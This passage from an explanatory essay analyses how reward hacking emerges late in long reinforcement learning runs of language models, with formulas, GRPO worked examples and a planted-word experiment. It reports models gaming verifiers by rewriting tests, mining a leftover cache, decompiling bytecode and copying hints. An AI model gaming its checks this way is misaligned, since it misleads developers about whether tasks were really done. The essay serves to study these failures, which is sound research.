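# Reward exploits that appear late in long reinforcement learning runs

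## What a reinforcement learning run is and how large such runs have become

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring procedure marks the attempt, and training then changes the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use RL as a later stage in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In the earlier stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers track pretraining by its loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on RL, the stage in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. OpenAI's *Perplexity and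 Intelligence* describes RL as only one of several techniques that draw out abilities the pretrained model already has.

A reasoning model is a language model that RL has trained to write out long working before it answers. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made the type widely known. If the procedure that scores the model's answers during training is flawed, the model can learn to earn high scores without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers usually try out a training recipe in a shorter or smaller pilot run first. If the pilot shows no reward hacking, the recipe may be sound, or the run may have ended before reward hacking appeared.

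### One step of training

Training starts from tasks whose results a program or another model can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a software project with a missing feature and a set of tests. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. A verifier, which may be an answer checker, a suite of unit tests or a judge model, scores each rollout. When the score comes from an automatic check of the outcome, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each task many times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. For coding, the essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes a thousand agents working on the same task in parallel, each in its own copy of the software environment.

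A common algorithm for turning scores into training is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each rollout with the others for the same task. Suppose the task is 47 × 86, the verifier awards 1 point if the final number is 4,042 and 0 otherwise, and the model makes eight attempts:

| Rollouts | What the model writes | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Correct working, answer 4,042 | 1 | +0.625 |
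| 3 | 47 × 80 = 3,750 and 47 × 6 = 292 (both wrong), total 4,042 | 1 | +0.625 |
| 4 to 7 | Slips in the working, wrong answers | 0 | −0.375 |
| 8 | No final answer | 0 | −0.375 |

Three of the eight rollouts succeed, so the group's average score is 3/8, or 0.375. A rollout's advantage is its score minus that average. The usual form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.484, which makes the advantages about +1.29 for the successes and −0.77 for the failures.

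The algorithm then updates the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. For each rollout, it works out which small changes to the weights would make that exact sequence of tokens more likely. It multiplies those changes by the rollout's advantage and averages the results, which pushes the model towards the text of rollouts 1 to 3 and away from the rest. In symbols, the direction of the update is the average of Aᵢ ∇ log p(rollout i) over the eight rollouts, where Aᵢ is the advantage and p is the probability that the model assigns to the rollout. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model. A real step pools many tasks before it changes the weights once, and the changed model then produces the next batch.

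Rollout 3 made two errors that happened to cancel, but it received as much reinforcement as the two correct rollouts because the verifier checked only the final number. The advantages depend entirely on differences within the group. If all eight rollouts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A task is saturated when nearly every rollout succeeds. If only one of the eight succeeds, its advantage is +0.875, the largest possible in a group of eight before the division, and the update strengthens whatever that rollout did, whether or not it solved the task honestly.

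### Earning the score without doing the task

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates the true reward, which expresses what the developers want, from the proxy reward, which the verifier gives, and calls the difference between them the proxy gap. Reward hacking, as used here, means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task, and an exploit is one way of doing so. The survey also cites a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs only where optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. In a long run, this definition could miss an exploit that a model uses on a growing share of tasks while it gets better at the others.

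Some exploits take advantage of a judge model's tendency to give longer answers higher marks. Training then reinforces padding, and answers get longer without becoming more useful. Similarly, if headings, bullet points or a confident tone raise the mark, training favours them even where the content is wrong. A verifier exploit manipulates the check itself. The simplest example is a coding model that rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes.

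Verifier exploits can also be much less crude. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes building training tasks by deleting a feature from a working codebase and asking the model to rewrite it, with the original tests as the verifier. In one case the model found a leftover type-checking cache, worked out its file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor says such workarounds grew more sophisticated as the model became more adept, which suggests that they might not have appeared in a short run. Cursor doesn't report a hack rate (the share of rollouts that use an exploit) or the step at which the workarounds began, so we don't know how late in the run they appeared.

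Wang and colleagues argue that a high proxy reward goes together with real quality early in training, but that strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the scoring procedure handles badly. Their framework, which organises other people's findings, gives a general reason to expect trouble with more training, but no figure for how much training is too much.

### Counting the size of a run

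The length of a run can be measured in several units. A step is one update of the weights, and an epoch is one full pass over the set of training tasks. Developers and outside analysts also count rollouts, tokens, computing operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a chip performs) and hours of chip time.

According to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, the RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight rollouts per problem. That is 46,080 rollouts. Epoch AI guessed from a graph that rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, which gives about 460 million tokens in total. Allowing six operations per token for each of the model's 14 billion parameters (its weights), it estimated that the stage took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the computing used in pretraining. The number of epochs depends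 on the size of the task set. The 90 steps used 5,760 problem slots, so the run would have passed once through a set of 5,760 problems or ten times through a set of 576.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with benchmark scores close to o1's, had a far larger RL stage, estimated in the same analysis at roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 2 trillion tokens. That is about 4,300 times as many tokens as Phi-4-reasoning's RL stage used but 15,000 times as many operations, because a bigger model needs more operations per token.

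Compute can also grow faster than the number of steps or rollouts within a single run. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps with 1,000 rollouts each, and the average answer grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. A step at the end uses about ten times the compute of a step at the start, but still makes one update from 1,000 rollouts. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of steps taken, total compute rises with the square of the step count, so a run with a hundred times the compute of its pilot makes only ten times as many updates. Rollouts can be even longer for coding agents, and Cursor reports some that span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

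Chip time is an even looser guide to how much computation a run used, because chips spend more of an RL run waiting than they do in pretraining. In a separate estimate of companies' compute spending, Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in RL and 15–35% in pretraining. Nvidia reported 140,000 chip-hours for the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which the 2025 analysis converted to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation. At 5–20% utilisation, the same chip-hours would give between 0.25 × 10²³ and 1 × 10²³ FLOP.

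The number of rollouts and the number of updates both matter for reward exploits, because training can reinforce an exploit only after it appears in a rollout, and reinforcement happens update by update. A headline such as "ten times the compute" doesn't specify either number.

### The growth of RL compute

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with a launch chart that showed o3 using ten times o1's training compute. The presenters did not say what kind of compute the chart measured. Epoch AI argued that it was almost certainly compute for the RL stage, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on AIME, a hard mathematics contest. A model trained with so little compute in total would be very unlikely to score that high.

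Epoch AI extrapolated that if RL compute kept rising tenfold every few months, it would reach the frontier of total training compute "perhaps within a year". After that, it could grow only as fast as total compute, about fourfold a year. The estimate relied on sparse evidence. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra each used more than 10²³ FLOP in their RL stages, while the largest whole training runs used more than 10²⁶. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on the RL stage and that all were hurrying to spend more.

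In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much performance improves as RL compute grows. A hundredfold increase in the compute a model uses to answer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so the full climb from 20% to 80% would need about 10,000 times more RL compute. Earlier work had equated a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the step from one GPT generation to the next, with a thousandfold increase in answering compute. Because RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as answering compute for the same gain, Ord estimated that matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

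Growth on this scale added little to the total cost of training while RL was a small share of it. Once RL matches pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that RL had matched pretraining for Grok 4 in July 2025.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the 10,000-fold figure deserves "a grain of salt". The figure comes from a handful of points on charts with the numbers removed, and the slope can vary with the algorithm. In one study at much smaller scale, a different RL algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO. This objection casts more doubt on the size of Ord's estimate than on its direction. If gains grow roughly with the logarithm of RL compute, developers who want them from RL must make their runs many times longer or larger, and a pilot of fixed size becomes an ever smaller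 fraction of the run it is meant to represent.

One of Ord's premises, that pretraining had stalled, is out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. RL is therefore not the only way left to improve models.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports a comparison by Kaplan of OpenAI models' pretraining losses with their scores on a broad index of capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but score 127, 142.5 and 149, so most of the difference between them came after pretraining.

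### What developers disclosed in 2026

The most definite public statements about RL in 2026 come from outside the three leading laboratories. In February, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reported 20 times more RL than the previous version received, on the same pretrained model, and said that post-training (everything after pretraining, RL included) used more compute than pretraining the base model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes RL runs of many thousands of steps, compared with 90 for Phi-4-reasoning. The runs were divided among three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety.

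Other evidence is less direct. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote that the laboratories were concentrating on scaling RL compute and that major gains were coming from it. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product head at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several laboratories, said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably under a quarter six months before. That figure is a share of one vendor's business, so it is weak evidence about compute.

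RL's share of the compute used to train a current frontier model is still unavailable. Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as IT之家 reported, but that figure is a total. The company's filing for a stock-market listing does not explain how it divides compute between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three regular public measures. This would help only if it listed RL separately, and even then it would not show the number of steps or rollouts.

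### The question

A short RL run may understate how much a model will cheat in a long one, because a rare exploit may never appear in the short run. Suppose a model produces some exploit in one rollout in 100,000 before RL has reinforced it (its base rate). A run the size of Phi-4-reasoning's, with 46,080 rollouts, would have about a 37% chance of containing at least one example. A run with DeepSeek-R1's 2 trillion tokens, if its rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, would contain about 2,000 examples before counting any effect of reinforcement. Whether the exploit then spreads depends on how strongly each update favours it and on how many updates follow.

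This worry has limits, because more training also makes a model better at honest solutions, and a model that can do the task gains less from cheating. Epoch AI, explaining why OpenAI did not give its larger GPT-4.5 more post-training, noted that scaling up this stage takes a lot of experimentation, which costs more on bigger models. Developers therefore have a reason to economise on pilots, and what they cut affects which exploits the pilots can reveal. Training on short answers saves compute and can keep the number of updates the same. Using fewer rollouts makes a rare exploit less likely to appear, and a smaller model may lack the skill to find an exploit that the full-sized model would.

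## The mathematics of an exploit that takes over late

A pilot run may show no exploit because it ended before the model ever produced one, before reinforcement made a rare exploit common, or while honest learning still dominated the updates. Simple formulas describe each of these delays. The delays depend on different features of a run, so a pilot can be long enough to rule out one and far too short to rule out another.

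### Waiting for the first example

If an exploit has base rate p, a single rollout avoids it with probability 1 − p, and N independent rollouts all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. At least one of them therefore contains it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the probability p that a rollout contains the exploit is one in ten million. A pilot of 200 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step produces 204,800 rollouts and has a 2% chance of containing at least one example. A full run of 5,000 steps with 8,192 rollouts per step produces about 41 million rollouts and has a 98% chance. The full run has only 25 times as many steps but 200 times as many rollouts. Even in the full run, the exploit tends to appear late. In half of such runs the first example would come after step 846, and about one run in sixty would contain none.

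The formula assumes a fixed base rate, but honest training can change it. A model that learns to use a debugger may open the test file more often, and an exploit that needs a skill the starting model lacks has a base rate of practically zero until the model learns that skill. The base rate can also vary across tasks. An average of one in ten million across 10,000 tasks could mean one in a thousand on a single task and zero on the others, and a pilot that leaves out that task cannot find the exploit however many rollouts it collects.

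A single example of the exploit may also have no effect, because its advantage is zero if the rest of its group solves the task honestly. If the rest of a group of eight fail, its advantage is +0.875, which dividing by the standard deviation raises to about 2.6. In a group of 64 with one success, the normalized advantage is about 7.9, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this effect as a bias in GRPO, which gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. This includes a rare exploit on a task the model otherwise fails.

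### Growth from a rare start

The odds of an exploit are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, p/(1 − p). Suppose that each step multiplies the odds by a constant factor eᵏ. After t steps they are eᵏᵗ × p/(1 − p). The hack rate reaches one half when the odds reach 1, which happens at step

t = ln((1 − p)/p) / k.

With k = 0.01, the odds grow by about 1% per step and double every 69 steps. The table gives the step at which the hack rate would reach each level.

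| Base rate | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 240 | 460 | 679 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 462 | 701 | 921 | 1,141 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,152 | 1,392 | 1,612 | 1,832 |

A graph of the bottom row would stay near zero for more than 1,100 steps, then climb from 10% to 90% over 440 steps and level off. The underlying growth rate never changes. The exploit becomes 2.7 times as common in the first hundred steps, but a rise from 1 to 2.7 in ten million is invisible on a scale from 0 to 100%. On a logarithmic scale, the same stretch would be a straight rising line. Early sampling would probably miss the exploit too. At step 800, about halfway to onset, the hack rate is 0.03%, and 1,000 rollouts from that checkpoint would contain no example about three times in four.

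The formula also implies that an exploit 100 times rarer takes over only 4.6/k steps later, or 460 steps here.

The constant factor comes from an idealised algorithm called natural policy gradient, which adjusts each update for how much it changes the model's output probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, in a simple setting where every action has its own adjustable score, each update multiplies an action's probability by an exponential of its advantage and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The rescaling cancels out of the odds, leaving k = η × (reward of the exploit − average reward of the alternatives), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

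This derivation assumes a constant reward gap, although the gap narrows as the model gets better at the honest task. It treats an exploit as one action with its own score, while a language model spreads it over many tokens and over weights that it uses for everything else. It also assumes exact updates, ignoring chance in which rollouts the model samples. That assumption fits the bottom row of the table poorly. With 8,192 rollouts per step, an exploit with a rate of one in ten million is absent from more than 99.9% of the early steps and cannot grow in them. Its rate would stay low for a long time and then jump. The smooth formula becomes reasonable once the exploit appears in most steps, which here means a rate of about one in 8,000.

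Plain policy gradient, the method without the adjustment, would be far slower. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the push on an action's score equals its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so a rare action gets a tiny push. If an exploit earns 1 and the alternative earns 0, the logarithm of the odds rises by about 2ηp(1 − p) per step, compared with η in the constant-factor version. While the exploit is rare, the waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/p, instead of to the logarithm of 1/p. Suppose we tune both versions so that the exploit's probability rises from 1% to one half in 460 steps. Starting from one in 10,000, the constant-factor version takes 921 steps to reach one half and the plain version takes about 42,500. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023),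 a survey, notes that the plain method can need exponentially many steps, and attributes this to cases where the best action starts with a probability near zero.

Real training probably falls somewhere between the two. In a small experiment with planted keywords, *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, found the logarithmic relation only above a base rate of about 1%. The base rate also doesn't fully predict onset. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a model with a higher initial hack rate could reach onset later than one with a lower rate.

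### Equal pay on a single task

So far the exploit has earned more than the alternatives. Suppose instead that the verifier awards 1 point to correct answers and exploits alike, and that on one task a model answers correctly in 30% of rollouts, uses an exploit in 1% and fails in 69%. The constant-factor update multiplies the rates of correct answers and exploits by the same amount at every step, so correct answers stay 30 times as common as exploits. Once the failures are gone, the model answers correctly 96.8% of the time, and the hack rate stops rising at 3.2%.

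Under plain policy gradient the exploit does worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that if a correct answer has probability c and the exploit has probability h, the log odds of the exploit against a correct answer change at a rate of (1 − h − c)(h − c). With h = 0.01 and c = 0.30, the rate is 0.69 × (0.01 − 0.30), or about −0.2, so the exploit becomes less likely relative to a correct answer. Its odds would rise only if it were already more likely than a correct answer.

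Whether the exploit takes over depends on whether training can separate good honest attempts from bad ones. If it can, training turns the failures into correct answers and the exploit stays marginal. If the honest method fails unpredictably, for reasons the model can't control, then trying honestly behaves like a single action with a 30% pass rate. An exploit that always passes then earns 0.7 more reward on average, which is enough for it to take over on one task.

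The reward gap between the exploit and the honest method can close as the honest method improves. When the honest method passes 99.9% of the time, the exploit earns only 0.001 more, and its growth rate falls 700-fold. But on a task that the model can't solve honestly at all, the gap stays at 1 throughout training. An exploit that earns no more reward than honest work on most tasks can therefore still take over if it earns more on a few and then spreads from them to the rest.

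### When the solvable tasks stop supplying a signal

Suppose a model trains on 100 tasks and can learn to solve 90 of them. The other ten can't be solved honestly, perhaps because their tests contain a mistake, but an exploit passes them. If a fraction p of the rollouts on a task succeed, each successful rollout has an advantage of 1 − p, so the total push towards the successful rollouts is p(1 − p). This push is largest when half the rollouts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail.

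Early in training, the honest success rate on the 90 solvable tasks is 0.3, and the exploit appears in 1% of rollouts on the other ten. The solvable tasks contribute 90 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 18.9 to the signal, and the exploit contributes 10 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.099, about 0.5% of the total. Later, the honest success rate reaches 0.999, and the solvable tasks contribute only 90 × 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.090. The exploit's rate hasn't changed, but it now makes up about 52% of the signal.

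The gradient towards the exploit has not grown in this example, so its larger share of the total matters only if something makes the exploit's learning speed depend on that share. Optimisers such as Adam do this in part, because they divide updates by the recent size of the gradients, which keeps the steps roughly constant in size even as the total gradient shrinks. If the whole update stayed the same size, the part of it that favours the exploit would grow about 100-fold. Large updates towards honest solutions may also overwrite small changes in weights that the tasks share, and that interference fades as the solvable tasks saturate. Without this rescaling or interference, saturation would not speed up the exploit at all.

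GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the calculation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives a signal of √(p(1 − p)) per task when groups are very large. The exploit's share of the signal is then 2.4% at the start and 26% at the end. The starting share is higher than it would be without the division because the division gives more weight to nearly hopeless tasks, and the final share is lower because the division also gives more weight to nearly solved tasks.

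In practice, groups are small, and a group contributes nothing unless it contains at least one success and one failure. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses the effects of this condition. At a 1% exploit rate, 92% of groups of eight contain no exploit. Averaging the divided signal over every possible outcome of a group of eight brings the late share back to about one half.

| Signal | Exploit's share when honest success is 0.3 | Exploit's share when honest success is 0.999 |
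|---|---|---|
| No division by standard deviation | 0.5% | 52% |
| Division, groups of 8 | 0.7% | 52% |
| Division, groups of 64 | 1.6% | 49% |
| Division, very large groups | 2.4% | 26% |

More rollouts per step make the first example of the exploit appear sooner, and more or larger steps make amplification happen sooner. When saturation happens depends on how quickly the model masters the honest tasks. A pilot that uses the full number of rollouts but stops when honest success is 0.6 could therefore produce the exploit many times without showing what happens after saturation.

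### Spread from one task to another

On the 90 solved tasks, the exploit earns no more reward than an honest answer. But the verifier doesn't penalise it there either, so an exploit learned on the ten impossible tasks can spread to the solved ones through the shared weights. Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for this. The exploit's share of accepted answers grows when the sum of two terms is positive. The first term, which they call hack bias, is never negative and is proportional to the exploit's current share, all else being equal. The second measures whether the changes that favour correct answers over failures also favour exploits over correct answers. This term can be positive or negative, so shared weights can either help or hinder the exploit.

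In simulations on simple one-shot choice problems, the outcome depended on what share of accepted answers were exploits at the start. At 10%, correctness and reward both improved. At 50%, correctness fell from the beginning. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, so a run that stopped early would have shown only the improvement.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The model started with a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying the hint earned the same reward as answering correctly. Copying probably took over because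 the same habit works on every prompt, so reinforcing it on one prompt also strengthens it on the others. The experiment shows that when tasks share weights, an exploit can take over even if it earns no more reward than a correct answer. It provides little evidence about exploits that start rare, since this one began as common as the correct answer.

### Earlier theory: over-optimising a learned reward

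Before automatic verifiers became common, researchers studied a gentler decline. Developers often trained models on scores from a reward model, a language model that learns from comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimizes such a score too strongly.

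Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the true reward. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under RL followed

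R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants for a given proxy.

By calculus, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, which makes d roughly proportional to steps. On that basis, a run whose gold score peaked at step 1,000 would lose the entire gain by about step 2,700, while its proxy score kept rising. In a 500-step pilot, both scores would rise.

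This decline is easier to forecast than a discrete exploit, because the coefficients already shape the early part of the curve. For a second method, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, Gao and colleagues chose a formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. An exploit that first appears at step 846 leaves no trace in earlier data. Gao and colleagues wrote that their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and that stronger models might do so and break the trend.

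They also found that larger proxy models and more comparison data reduced the decline. A penalty on KL divergence acted like stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Later work has extended the formula in two ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of comparison data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clear rule. They proved, in a simplified setting, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence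 allowed or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The formula closely fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify extending a run by only about 2.3 units of KL divergence.

All of this concerns a learned score that becomes less reliable as the model's answers move away from those the score was trained on. If a unit test accepts a particular cheat, it does so throughout the run, and only how often the model uses the cheat changes.

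### Earlier theory: Goodhart's law and early stopping

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this effect in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. They paired each true reward with a series of increasingly different proxies and optimised each proxy progressively harder. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so an imperfect proxy can lead to a late decline, but doesn't always.

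Their explanation is geometric. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state. All the achievable lists together form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction and the policy starts inside the solid, the true reward rises at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face and slides along it. If the part of the proxy's direction that lies along the face is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward then falls. A short run against any such proxy looks successful because the policy hasn't yet reached a face.

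Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. Training continues while the proxy reward gained per unit of movement stays above sin θ times the steepest possible gain, where θ is an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the gain falls below half its maximum if θ is 30 degrees, or below about 17% if θ is 10 degrees. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

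The proof requires a finite set of states and actions and a correct bound θ on the angle. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule can fail as badly as training with no stopping rule. For a language model, nobody can list every state and action, and estimating their frequencies from rollouts would take a lot of compute and give noisy results. The developer would also need to know in advance how wrong the verifier is, including about exploits no one has seen yet.

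The newer theory of verifier errors replaces the angle with quantities that a developer can count. Correctness equals the acceptance rate multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are truly correct. If acceptance rises from 80% to 90% while exploits grow from 10% to 25% of accepted answers, correctness drops from 72% to 67.5% even though the reward curve goes up. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot in general detect this drop from the training record alone (prompts, answers, scores and weights), because the record would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting it takes information from outside the verifier. In their digit task, they checked accepted answers for true correctness and used the results to correct each update. Correctness on test prompts reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.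 Exact checks are easy in that task, which is seldom true of a large coding project.

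## A small experiment on rare exploits and on tasks too easy or too hard

In May 2026 Prime Intellect published a small experiment that measures two of these delays: how long a rare exploit needs to take over, and how long an honest task can delay it. The company planted an exploit in the training of a very small language model. The exploit was a single word, so a program could count it without error. Each run cost under a dollar and took about half an hour, so the company could repeat the training with one condition changed at a time.

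### The planted word

The model was Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step. Most tasks asked for short pieces of prose that followed rules a program can check, in the style of IFEval, a standard test of how well models follow instructions. One task asked for a short response about the benefits of exercise and set nine rules, including exactly five sentences, no commas, all lowercase and the word "energy" at least twice.

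The score had two parts. The visible reward measured how well the response kept the rules. The hidden reward was 1 if the response contained an arbitrary word, usually "silver", and 0 otherwise. The prompts never mentioned the word. Training used the weighted sum

score = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden,

where w is the weight of the hidden reward. Adding the word pays unless it costs the response more than w/(1 − w) of its visible reward. With a weight of 0.2, for example, a response could break a quarter of the rules to fit the word in and still come out level. Prime Intellect's account leaves out the weight it used, the number of rollouts per prompt and whether it repeated any run, so the smaller differences in its results are hard to interpret.

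### Rare words took longer

To study the base rate, the company dropped the rules and asked only for a story about an ancient forest. It picked six words that suit such a story to very different degrees and trained a separate model with each as the bonus word.

| Bonus word | Base rate | Chance that a starting batch of 128 contains it | Step at which half the responses contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
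| Whisper | 83.59% | 100% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | over 99.9% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 87% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 45% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 33% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 18% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

A model that almost never put "Tuesday" in a forest story did so in nearly half its stories after 100 training steps. Prime Intellect concluded that rare exploits take over slowly, but that there is no "rarity floor" below which an exploit is safe.

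The amplification formula, t = ln((1 − p)/p)/k, where p is the base rate and k is the growth per step in the log odds, fits these figures for "Forgotten" and "Midnight" almost exactly when k is near 0.23. At that value, the odds of the word grow by about 26% per step and double every three steps. This agrees with the company's estimate that, above a base rate of about 1%, each doubling of the base rate saves three to five steps. The evidence is weak, however, because "Whisper" was past one half before training began. That leaves only two words to support the fit, and one free constant can always be made to match one of them.

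The formula fails below 1%, where it predicts 25 steps for "Copper" and 28 for "Tuesday". Plain policy gradient, which updates a rare action in proportion to its probability, is off by much more in the other direction. The table compares the predictions, with plain policy gradient tuned to match "Forgotten".

| Bonus word | Observed | Constant growth (k = 0.23) | Same growth, but only in batches that contain the word | Plain policy gradient |
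|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| Ocean | 44 | 23 | 27 | 147 |
| Copper | 45 | 25 | 32 | 218 |
| Tuesday | over 100 | 28 | 46 | 431 |

Prime Intellect attributes the extra delay to an early search phase. At a base rate of 0.16%, only about one batch in five contains "Tuesday", and the others have nothing to reinforce. The fourth column of the table estimates this effect by letting the odds grow at the full rate, but only in steps whose batch contains the word. By this estimate, the search phase adds 18 steps for "Tuesday" and 4 for "Ocean". It explains some, but less than half, of the extra delay for each of the three rare words.

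Errors in the base rates could account for some of the rest. All six rates are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company measured them on 640 responses and that "Tuesday" appeared in only one. That is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 25,000 and one in 115. If the true rate were one in 2,000, the same calculation would put "Tuesday" at about step 100. If the company chose only words that had appeared at least once, its estimates for the rarest words would also tend to be too high. But the rates for "Ocean" and "Copper" would have to be overestimates too, and three errors in the same direction would be something of a coincidence.

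It is also possible that the use of an awkward word grows more slowly. When the company rewarded "Tuesday", nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points, with "iron" up 20 points and "seven" up 12. The model had moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories, where a weekday fits. Rewarding "Copper" had almost no side effects, since a forest story can easily contain a copper key. Awkwardness may explain why "Tuesday" was so late, but it can't explain why "Copper" took 45 steps.

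This error could falsely reassure a developer planning a pilot run. If they had fitted the formula to the common words, they would have expected "Tuesday" by step 28, and might have taken a clean result at step 40 as proof that it was harmless.

Other training runs support the general pattern. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics problems with a hint that it could exploit. With a direct hint, the model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. It took progressively longer when using the hint required one, two or three steps of reasoning, but every version ended near the maximum. Deng and colleagues found that collecting more rollouts per prompt, up to 64 instead of 16, made exploitation start earlier in coding tasks, as the discovery explanation predicts.

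The claim that there is no floor still goes beyond the data. The rarest word had a base rate of about one in 640, and its run ended before reaching one half. An exploit with a base rate of one in 100,000 would have only a 12% chance of appearing in the 12,800 rollouts of such a run, so a run of fixed length does have a kind of floor.

### Tasks that are too hard, too easy, or improvable

The company next changed how the visible reward was calculated, which affected how hard that reward was to earn. The company kept the prompts and the hidden bonus for "silver" the same.

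| How the visible reward worked | What happened to it during training | Step at which half the responses contain "silver" |
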